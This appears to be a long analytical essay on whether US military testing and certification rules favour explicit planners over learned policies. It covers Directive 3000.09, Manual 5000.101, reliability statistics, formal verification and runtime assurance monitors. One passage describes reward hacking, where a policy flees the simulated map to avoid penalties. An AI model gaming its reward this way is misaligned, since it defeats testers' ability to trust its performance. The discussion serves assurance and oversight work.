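# Military reliability requirements and the choice between explicit planners and learned policies

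## Planners, policies and the evidence each can offer

Armed forces use software to choose actions, such as routing uncrewed aircraft, steering vessels through traffic, matching interceptors to incoming missiles and drafting plans for headquarters staff. Engineers can build it in two broad ways. They can write down how the situation works and what counts as a good outcome, then have a program search for the best action. Or they can train a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, until it produces good actions. Before a military fields either kind, testers test it and an authority has to approve it.

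Military reliability requirements may push developers towards explicit planners, because testers can read a planner's written objective but cannot read a trained network in the same way. That shift would also matter for AI safety. A planner searches for whatever scores best under its objective, which raises concerns about badly chosen objectives, whereas researchers still disagree about how far trained networks pursue goals at all.

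### One task, solved twice

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must reach a point 20 kilometres away while a second aircraft crosses its path. Tracking software supplies the position, speed and heading of both. Every ten seconds the uncrewed aircraft can turn left, hold its course or turn right.

An explicit planner is software that chooses what to do by searching over possible actions, using a written model and a written objective. The model here is a handful of equations that predict where both aircraft will be after each choice, assuming the other one flies straight. The objective function is a formula that scores outcomes, such as the estimated seconds to the destination plus a penalty of 1,000 if the two aircraft pass within 500 metres of each other. With three options at each step, looking six steps ahead gives 3^6, or 729, possible sequences. The planner scores all of them, carries out the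 first action of the sequence with the lowest score, and repeats the search ten seconds later with updated positions.

A tester can examine the planner's model, objective and search limit before anyone flies. The model has a visible weakness because real pilots turn. The tester can also see from the objective that the planner will take a safe detour that adds 40 seconds, because 40 is less than the penalty of 1,000 for a near miss. If the penalty were mistakenly set to 10, the planner would choose the near miss, and anyone reading the formula could predict that. The search looks six steps ahead, which covers one minute, so a conflict 90 seconds away has no influence on the choice. Doubling the look-ahead raises the count to 531,441 sequences, which the onboard computer may not be able to search in time.

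A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions whose parameters come from training. For tasks with a sequence of choices, engineers often use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. To train a policy for an aircraft, they would build a simulator, generate many varied encounters, and award 100 points for arriving, deducting 1 for every ten-second step and 1,000 for a near miss. The network first chooses actions more or less at random. After each batch of simulated flights, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. Eventually the engineers freeze the parameters and load the network onto the aircraft without the reward function. In flight, the network computes a turn from positions and speeds in one pass of arithmetic, without any search.

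A tester can study the learned policy's training encounters (including whether any of the other aircraft turned), its reward, and how the finished network behaves when run. The tester can also inspect the parameters, but the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that they rarely have a plain meaning in terms of the problem. A sensible reward can still produce a bad policy, so testers have to look for "reward hacking", in which training finds a policy that exploits a gap between the simulator and the world. For example, if the simulated flight ended without penalty at the edge of the map, a policy could get a decent score by leaving the map whenever another aircraft came near.

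This policy still depends on separate tracking software. In an end-to-end learned system, one trained network turns sensor input into action, here camera images into movements of the control surfaces, with no hand-written stage between. The tester then loses the intermediate quantities, such as an estimated position of the other aircraft to compare with the true one. The requirement also becomes hard to write. Engineers train networks to detect people in camera images because nobody can spell out by hand what a person looks like. For the same reason, according to *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), they have no complete specification to check the result against.

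Plenty of military software is neither an explicit planner nor a learned policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems as deterministic if-then code whose accidents engineers could at least trace afterwards. Such rules map situations to actions, as a learned policy does, but a person writes them. They involve no search, so preferring hand-written rules does not imply preferring planners.

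Testers, though, treat rules and planners alike. The Department of Defense puts search and heuristic optimisation (methods for finding good answers when exact ones take too long) in one class with rule-based expert systems and calls that class "just software". It reserves its warnings for machine learning, where a small change in input can produce a large change in output and the worst case can be far worse than the average. If an aircraft keeps 800 metres of separation at one speed and 780 at a slightly higher one, testers normally assume that the separation will be similar at speeds in between. With a learned component, that assumption can miss the worst behaviour.

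Planners are harder to test than the phrase "just software" suggests. In an exactly head-on encounter, a left turn and a right turn score the same, so a tracking error of one metre can change which one the planner chooses. Testers can use the scoring formula to find where such ties occur, but this gets harder as models grow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that large conventional algorithms "can also be nearly impossible to analyze" thoroughly.

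Formal verification, which proves by mathematics or exhaustive computation that a property holds in every case a model covers, is also easier with hand-written software. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense regards its use on machine learning as largely a research matter, and cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Such tools could well verify the small network in the example, which has perhaps a dozen inputs and three outputs. A network that takes in camera images is much harder to verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) groups the methods into three families. The first divides the world into a finite number of states and checks them, which accommodates the widest range of requirements. The second computes every state the vehicle could reach. The third searches for a "certificate", a function whose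 values prove that the vehicle stays in a safe region or eventually settles, and covers the narrowest range of requirements. All three prove properties of a model, so if the model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, the proof holds only under that assumption.

### Mixed designs

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, describe the usual software of an autonomous vehicle as a pipeline of perception, localisation, planning and control, and note that developers increasingly use learned components in these stages. The resulting hybrid system uses both explicit and learned parts to turn sensor data into actions.

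In one common arrangement, learned perception feeds a planner. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle with a trained vision component, route-finding software that may consist of written rules, and a third component that combines the two to brake and steer. Another hybrid uses a learned evaluation to guide search. In the aircraft task, a network could estimate how each of the 729 sequences will turn out after the first minute, and the planner would add that estimate to the score. Anyone could still read the search code, but the choice would depend on an estimate that nobody can work out by hand.

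Engineers can also put a learned policy under a hand-written monitor, an arrangement called runtime assurance. Shield AI (2025), a US defence company, places such a monitor between its Hivemind mission software and the aircraft's flight controls, where it intervenes if the aircraft is at risk of hitting the ground or another aircraft. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* describes this as the typical route to assurance, in which designers take responsibility for safety away from the learned component. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper by operations researchers, instead proposes building constraints into the learned system by embedding an optimisation solver in it. Training runs through the solver, so the outputs respect the constraints by construction.

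Because some systems combine explicit planners with learned policies, a tester can learn little from a system's label. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI reports using reinforcement learning "where appropriate" in its work on an experimental fighter, which leaves open which decisions it governs. The Washington think tank CNAS recommends in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that contracts require suppliers to disclose which elements use AI techniques that raise new assurance problems, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI".

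### What a clean test record proves

Four terms recur in military approvals. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, for example that an aircraft stays at least 500 metres from other aircraft. Validation checks that the specified system does what its users need in real conditions. A system can pass verification but fail validation, for instance if 500 metres is too little near a manoeuvring fighter. Test and evaluation means running the system in trials and judging the results. US practice divides it into developmental testing, which is mainly for characterising a system and finding its faults while engineers can still fix them, and operational testing, in which military users try the system under realistic conditions. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system may be used for a stated purpose.

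Suppose the aircraft flies n encounters without a near miss. If each encounter independently has probability p of a near miss, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest near-miss probability consistent with the record at 95% confidence. If p were any higher, n encounters without a near miss would occur less than 5% of the time. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n.

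| Trials without failure | Upper bound on p (95% confidence) | Flying time at ten minutes a trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5%, about 1 in 10 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million | 500,000 hours |

The testing in the last row would take one aircraft 57 years of continuous flight. A single failure during testing raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Simulation can supply millions of trials overnight, but the results apply only to the simulator until someone shows that it resembles real flight.

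The bound assumes that the software stays fixed and that the test conditions are representative. Strictly, retraining a network or changing a planner's penalty restarts the count, and if a system keeps learning in service, its test results describe it only as it was when tested. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system may face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other factors. However many combinations exist, 3,000 trials drawn at random from real operations would support the 1-in-1,000 claim. But nobody can sample at random from a future war, especially one in which the enemy studies the system and looks for its weaknesses.

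It is also doubtful that the tests are independent, because 3,000 flights against the same scripted opponent in the same calm weather are close to one flight repeated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, handle this by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a failure follows a failure. However, for the cautious prior beliefs analysed in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who doubts independence has nearly the same confidence after failure-free testing as one who accepts it.

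The formula doesn't consider what is inside the aircraft, so a planner and a learned policy with the same 3,000 clean encounters get the same bound. If assurance favours planners, it must be because of other kinds of evidence. Bayesian versions of the calculation show how much such evidence can reduce the testing needed. Suppose an assessor gives a system a 90% chance of having no relevant fault, and otherwise assumes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the unacceptable rate that is hardest to detect. Raising the assessor's confidence to 95% then takes about 750 clean trials, compared with about 2,900 when starting from 50%.

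An assessor needs evidence for the starting figure, the prior confidence that a system is free of faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) derives it from history, essentially the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved free of faults in long use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing a self-driving vehicle needs to a feasible amount. Learned policies have a much shorter history than conventional flight software, which has decades of it, and their design is much less readable. This is probably the best statistical reason to expect a bias towards planners, though it weakens as more learned systems build up good records.

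### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that developers who must satisfy military testers and certifiers choose explicit planners, with a written model, objective and search, over learned policies more often than they would without those requirements. A weaker version, for hybrid systems, is that assurance requirements determine where developers can use learning, for example in perception or beneath a monitor, but do not change how much they use overall.

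A planner inside a certified system is poor evidence for either version, since the developers might have chosen it even without a certification requirement. Better evidence would be a record of engineers rejecting a stronger learned design because they could not get it approved, or of one company using learned policies only where certification isn't required. If an authority cleared a learned policy for unsupervised use with no explicit fallback, that would count heavily against the strong version. So would a finding that planners are just as common in comparable uncertified products.

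Officials have come close to stating the hypothesis. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense expects machine learning to need more extensive testing than procedural software, and warns of a trade-off when the design with the best expected performance also has much higher costs and longer delays. The department thus counts the testing burden as one reason for choosing a design, but doesn't claim that it usually decides the choice. Edwards Air Force Base went further in a release about the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown under the control of learned software. It said that traditional autonomy had flown for decades, while machine learning had been "historically prohibited due to high risk and lack of independent control".

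In the same release, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, denied this, saying of the X-62A flights, "We've fundamentally changed the conversation by showing this can be executed safely and responsibly". Safety pilots on board could disengage the software, so the flights show that learned control can enter a supervised test programme, which is still short of certification for service. Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* contrasts the X-62A with the older practice of "rules-based programming", so the history, too, is evidence for hand-written software in general more than for search.

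Some engineers respond to assurance demands by changing how they train policies. Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, study nearly the same task as the one described above. They identify the unpredictability of reinforcement learning and the lack of formal verification standards as obstacles, and propose a learning framework meant to make the resulting policies easier to verify. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, presents a procedure for qualifying safety-critical learned agents, including a hazard analysis designed for end-to-end learning. In one reported case, adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. This shows that testing can guide training, though a 5% failure rate is still far higher than an aircraft certifier would accept.

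Causes other than certification could produce the same preference for planners. Training data may be scarce, since recordings of combat against a foreign adversary are hard to obtain. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem by generating its own experience, but it then depends on the simulator. Onboard computing may also be limited, and the Department of Defense advises programmes to check a model's demands for power, cooling and computation before they compare alternatives. Limited computing can instead favour a learned policy, because a small trained network may run on less hardware than a planner that scores half a million sequences.

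Legacy designs and suppliers are a third possibility. The congressional watchdog GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major US weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so a system arriving now may use an architecture that its supplier chose in the mid-2010s. Operator trust is another possibility. CNAS warns that the novel tactics a system learns in training can improve its performance but hinder its adoption if developers neglect the concerns of testers and operators. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* recommends using reinforcement learning to reroute uncrewed aircraft in seconds, with operators judging the plans and using the time gained to work out better ones by their usual methods.

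These explanations predict different patterns. If data are the bottleneck, learning should be common wherever images or recordings are plentiful, even under strict certification. If computing power is the bottleneck, headquarters software should use more learning than small aircraft do. If legacy systems matter, old and new programmes should differ in their use of learning even under the same rules. Operator trust is the hardest to separate from assurance, because test reports are one of the main things operators can use to judge a system.

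## What the Pentagon's autonomy and testing rules require

If testing demands push developers towards planners, the rules for weapon programmes should show some sign of it. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons, Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for operational testing of AI, and a 2025 guidebook advises on developmental testing. The directive and the manual call for evidence that is easier to produce for some designs than for others, though neither prescribes an architecture.

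### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, even when software then tracks the target, times the shot and guides the weapon to it.

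This definition doesn't depend on how the software works. If an operator marks one tank on a screen and an end-to-end learned system flies a munition into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. A munition that attacks anything whose radar emissions match a stored list is autonomous, even if its selection logic is twenty lines of hand-written code. An operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" describes a class of targets and doesn't count as a selection.

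Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation and testing, but the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore doesn't cover an unarmed aircraft that plans its way around traffic, or most planning software in headquarters.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to part of this boundary in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that software which combines sensor feeds and assigns targets can select and engage targets in exactly the directive's sense, and they want the definition to cover it explicitly. That would bring more explicit planners under the directive, since assigning weapons to targets is a standard optimisation problem. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing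 them.

### What the tests have to show

The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons within its scope will function as anticipated, stay within set limits and rarely fail. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required the same measures to "ensure" this. No finite number of trials can ensure it, so the newer wording is more realistic, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

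The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and the department explicitly rules out achieving this with a weapon that never fires.

Weapons must work against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This requirement doesn't clearly favour either architecture. An enemy who learns that a planner models other aircraft as flying straight can turn at the last moment, and one who captures the planner can calculate its response to any manoeuvre. An enemy can also probe a learned policy for inputs that cause bad actions. Testers are more likely to anticipate the planner's weakness because they can read its assumptions, but that doesn't make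 the weakness harder to exploit.

The limits on time and area are easier to satisfy. A weapon must complete an engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Engineers can wrap almost any mission software in a timer and a position check that cancel the attack if it exceeds either limit. The requirement therefore favors designs with a separate, readable set of limits, but developers can still use a learned policy within them. The position check depends on an accurate position estimate, which enemy jamming may prevent.

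A clause that the Department of Defense added in 2023 comes closest to favoring one architecture. It requires designers, where appropriate, to choose technology and data that the relevant staff can inspect, audit and explain. Unlike a learned policy, a planner can log every option it scored and show why it chose one. But the department's AI principle of traceability, which the directive incorporates, concerns auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A team could probably satisfy that principle with good records of how it trained a network, even if it couldn't explain any single decision the network made.

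The rules for later changes suit hand-written software better than learned policies. After initial operational testing, testers check that changes have not degraded critical safety features and look for new "operating states". If a change alters which states can lead to which, the whole system may need another operational test. These checks are straightforward for software with named modes such as search, track and attack. A network that turns sensor readings into actions has no list of modes unless engineers put it inside software that defines them.

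Other provisions suit learned systems. Tests of AI must confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which comes close to describing retraining. Before fielding, reviewers must also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For a planner, engineers might add a penalty to the objective function, and testers could read the change. Retraining a network may take only hours, but the tests that follow can take much longer because any part of its behaviour might have changed.

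### A review that nobody had to undergo

Certain autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, the scope for human judgement, the plans for testing and the legal review. Four uses are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised defence of crewed platforms and occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks by materiel, such as missiles
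- operator-supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel, an exemption added in 2023
- non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

The second exemption covers air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot in their usual role. Some of the longest-serving autonomous weapons, which run on hand-written rules, therefore don't need the review.

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson stated that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the statement and a Congressional Research Service report from the same year to the same effect. So more than six years after the policy began, the review had produced no evidence about how senior officials would treat a learned policy or a planner. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, so outsiders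 can't easily tell what has happened since.

Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps programmes had stayed within the exemptions to avoid it. The second explanation has some support. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, some leaders in the department interpreted the original review as, in practice, a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. But a programme could avoid the review by leaving target selection to an operator, and could then use any amount of learning for tracking and guidance. Such a deterrent would discourage autonomy in choosing targets without giving programmes a reason to prefer planners to learned policies.

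The 2023 revision was intended to clear up the confusion. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense the following month that he thought the revision's clearer procedure was meant to give project managers "a green light".

Department of Defense officials must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms differ so much from the approved version's that it falls outside the original approval. Replacing an approved planner with a learned policy could well meet that test. The reverse change could too, so the clause favors whichever design was approved first. If the first generation of approved weapons uses planners, the clause may look like a preference for planners when it actually discourages switching in either direction.

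The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a learned policy can take part in trials without approval for fielding. In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version dropped that exception, though it still requires legal reviews elsewhere in the text. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers, in a provision that also covers legal reviews. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

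### The missing procedures for reinforcement learning

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion was still in place in April 2025, four months after the manual took effect.

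Under the manual's procedures, developers train a network on one dataset and tune it on another. Testers then evaluate it on an independent dataset that the developers never see, which includes some examples unlike anything in training. They measure quantities such as precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the network reports).

Testing on withheld data works for a network that finds tanks in photographs, because each photograph has a right answer. An uncrewed aircraft's left turn is harder to score, because whether it was right depends on what the other aircraft does next, and the turn itself changes the situations that follow. Testers could withhold encounters instead of photographs and measure how often the policy causes a near miss. But the manual doesn't specify how many encounters are enough, which simulator to trust or how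 skilled the opponents should be, so someone would have to decide.

The exclusion doesn't forbid anyone to field a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't exempt the policy from testing either. Directive 3000.09 still applies to weapons, and the department's general instruction on operational testing, as the manual describes it, has no such exclusion. Because there is no agreed procedure, the programme and its testers have to work out their own.

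The lack of an established test procedure could discourage or help a developer. The manager of a large programme wants to know years ahead what evidence will be enough, so a design without such a procedure carries an extra risk of delay, and a planner or a supervised network looks safer. A small team in a hurry may find it convenient that the manual doesn't require it to build an independent test dataset or hand over details of its training. The large programme better fits the hypothesis that assurance favours planners, though the pressure there comes from immature test methods and would ease as they improved.

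Generative AI, a class of learned systems, reached wartime use even though the manual on operational testing of AI excluded it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the 2026 war in Iran, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. People remained responsible for those attacks, and software that advises staff faces different rules from a weapon.

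It is unclear how the manual applies to mixed systems, such as an aircraft in which a supervised network finds targets and a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers towards them. The manual requires testers to consider each model and their combined results, yet it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The most natural reading is that the detector and the complete aircraft go through the manual's procedures, but the manual sets no procedures for the steering policy alone. Testers might then discover a fault in that policy only in trials of the whole aircraft, when it is expensive to fix.

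The manual defines AI as machine-based systems that make decisions for human-defined objectives, which is broad enough to include planners. But it also describes AI-enabled systems as deriving their logic from training data, unlike conventional systems, whose logic people write by hand. A planner with no learned parts would be covered if it controls an autonomous vehicle, but it has no training data to document, so much of the specialised work that the Department of Defense asks for would not apply. This gives planners an advantage that comes from paperwork as much as from any judgement about safety.

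The manual also calls for testers to evaluate how well people can interpret a model's decisions and predict its actions, including when it operates outside its expected range. It sets no pass mark for this. A learned policy that users can't interpret would get a worse report, and officials deciding whether to field it would have to weigh that against its performance.

### Methods that suit different designs

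Developmental testers have a wider choice of methods. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems has sections on black-box components, code isolation, formal verification, cognitive instrumentation and runtime assurance. How each method works suggests which designs it helps.

| Topic | What testers have to work with | Design that benefits most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box components | Inputs and outputs only | Neither; a planner and a network with the same record look alike |
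| Code isolation | Boundaries that stop a fault or update in one part from affecting another | Modular systems, including those with a learned part |
| Formal verification | A precise property and a model small enough to analyse | Short hand-written programs, simple planners and small networks |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Records of what the software perceived and how it chose | Planners |
| Runtime assurance | A trusted monitor and a safe backup | Learned policies under a monitor |

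Planners and learned policies differ most clearly in what cognitive instrumentation can record. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft turns left, into the path of another. If a planner chose the turn, its records would show whether the tracking software got the other aircraft's position wrong or the planner mispredicted that aircraft's path. With a learned policy that uses the same tracking software, testers could still check the position but not a predicted path, because the policy may never have computed one. With an end-to-end learned system, they would have neither record.

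A planner loses this advantage if its supplier keeps the code secret, since it too becomes a black box. CNAS's proposal that suppliers disclose which elements use AI would help testers identify which parts to examine. The manual goes further for the systems it covers, and tells test organisations to seek contract terms giving them access to the trained parameters, training data and training methods.

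Code isolation and runtime assurance make learned components easier to accept. If a learned mission policy can only send requests across a fixed interface, engineers can retrain it without reopening the flight-control code, and a monitor can reject dangerous requests. An end-to-end learned system may have no such internal boundary. The guidance therefore seems to favour hybrids over both pure planners and end-to-end learning. This fits the weaker version of the hypothesis, that assurance affects where developers use learning more than how much they use.

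### Pressure to move faster

Since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have pushed for less oversight of testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive).

The cut matters for Directive 3000.09 because the 2023 version requires further testing of new operating states in a weapon's software "as directed by" the test office. The 2012 version required it for every new state. A smaller office will presumably have less time to direct this testing and to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning.

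In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon also adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon wanted contract changes that would have removed Anthropic's safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and it took coercive action against the company when Anthropic refused.

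On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced commercial models available without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum still requires testing. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

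Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition concerns only behaviour and favours neither explicit planners nor learned policies. Robustness extends reliability to conditions outside those intended. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Engineers can provide it from outside the system with an operator or a monitor.

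Steerability is more closely tied to design. The White House defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". In an explicit planner, engineers do this by editing the objective function, which the next search then uses. With a learned policy, they usually have to change the reward, retrain, and test whether the new behaviour matches the new reward. Some policies accept a goal as an input, and users can instruct a language model in words, but training determines how faithfully either responds. A strict reading of steerability would favour planners, but nothing in the memorandum indicates that this was intended, and its emphasis on frontier models suggests the opposite.

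Those frontier models are mostly generative AI, which Manual 5000.101 excludes. The memorandum may eventually close this gap. It gave the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified.

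NSPM-11 also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by a review every year. That deadline passed on 3 September. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though an unannounced update is possible. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

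Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worries that the department will change its policy before thinking through the consequences. He wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department would consider in the update, and told NOTUS he had received no reply. Horowitz, now out of government, is less worried about the revision. He expects the military to prioritise reliability in its own weapons, and thinks the 2023 text is adaptable to new technology. He would still like Congress to codify the human role in decisions about force.

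Horowitz's confidence is partly reasonable, because commanders don't want weapons that fail. But rare failures may not appear until a weapon is widely used, and commanders in a war may accept risks that testers would not.

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human operator in the loop. It provides a route to approval for weapons that select and attack targets without further operator input. An operator who activates such a weapon and sets its limits may have exercised that judgment without ever seeing the target. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The quality of testing matters more for these weapons than that statement implies.

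The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. If the incident reports recorded whether a planner or a learned policy was in control, they could be especially useful for comparing the two, since they would show how each fails in the field. The provisions were not yet law on 3 December 2026, when The Washington Sun reported in "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" that members were considering adding chip restrictions to the bill.

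## Software safety and airworthiness standards

The Pentagon's autonomy policies rest on older engineering standards that apply to software whether or not it learns. MIL-STD-882E governs how weapon programmes assess hazards, DO-178C covers the development of aircraft software, and MIL-HDBK-516C lists criteria for judging whether a military aircraft is safe to fly. All three call for test results and evidence of how engineers designed and checked the software, because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates.

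### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the standard case that testing cannot feasibly show life-critical software to be reliable enough, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n bound for failure-free testing, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with ten thousand copies of the software running day and night.

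Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which testers find faults, but there is too little data once failures become rare. Redundancy means having separate teams write several versions of the software, in the hope that they won't all fail together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both fail about once in a million hours. Showing that the overlap is small enough takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. The same problem affects a learned controller and its monitor if both depend on the same satellite signal.

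Littlewood largely agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finding that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that teams which merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

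These positions are compatible because modest reliability targets can be tested. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 flight hours without a failure, which a fleet of cheap drones could complete in a few months.

### Grading software by its authority

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. It therefore grades software by how much harm a mishap could cause and how much control the software has.

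A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, hospitalize three people or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cost at least $100,000 or injure someone badly enough to miss work, and negligible mishaps cause less harm than that. Engineers combine the severity with one of five software control categories to get a criticality index.

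| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
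| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits code analysis, and index 3 also omits design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

A neural network with sole control of an uncrewed aircraft near airliners, where a collision would be catastrophic, is in category 1 and gets index 1. Adding an independent monitor with time to take over moves the network to category 2 but leaves the index at 1, so the required rigour is the same. To reach index 2, the engineers need redundant, independent safeguards for every hazardous condition, and another controller or a person must complete each of the network's commands. The engineers can then skip the code analysis but must still analyse the requirements, architecture and design.

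Partitioning can therefore lower the index under the standard. One monitor lowers it from 1 to 2 for critical hazards, but catastrophic hazards require more than one monitor to lower it. The safeguards also add work, because the standard treats anything that mitigates a catastrophic or critical hazard as potentially safety-critical. Civil practice can give monitors more credit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance.

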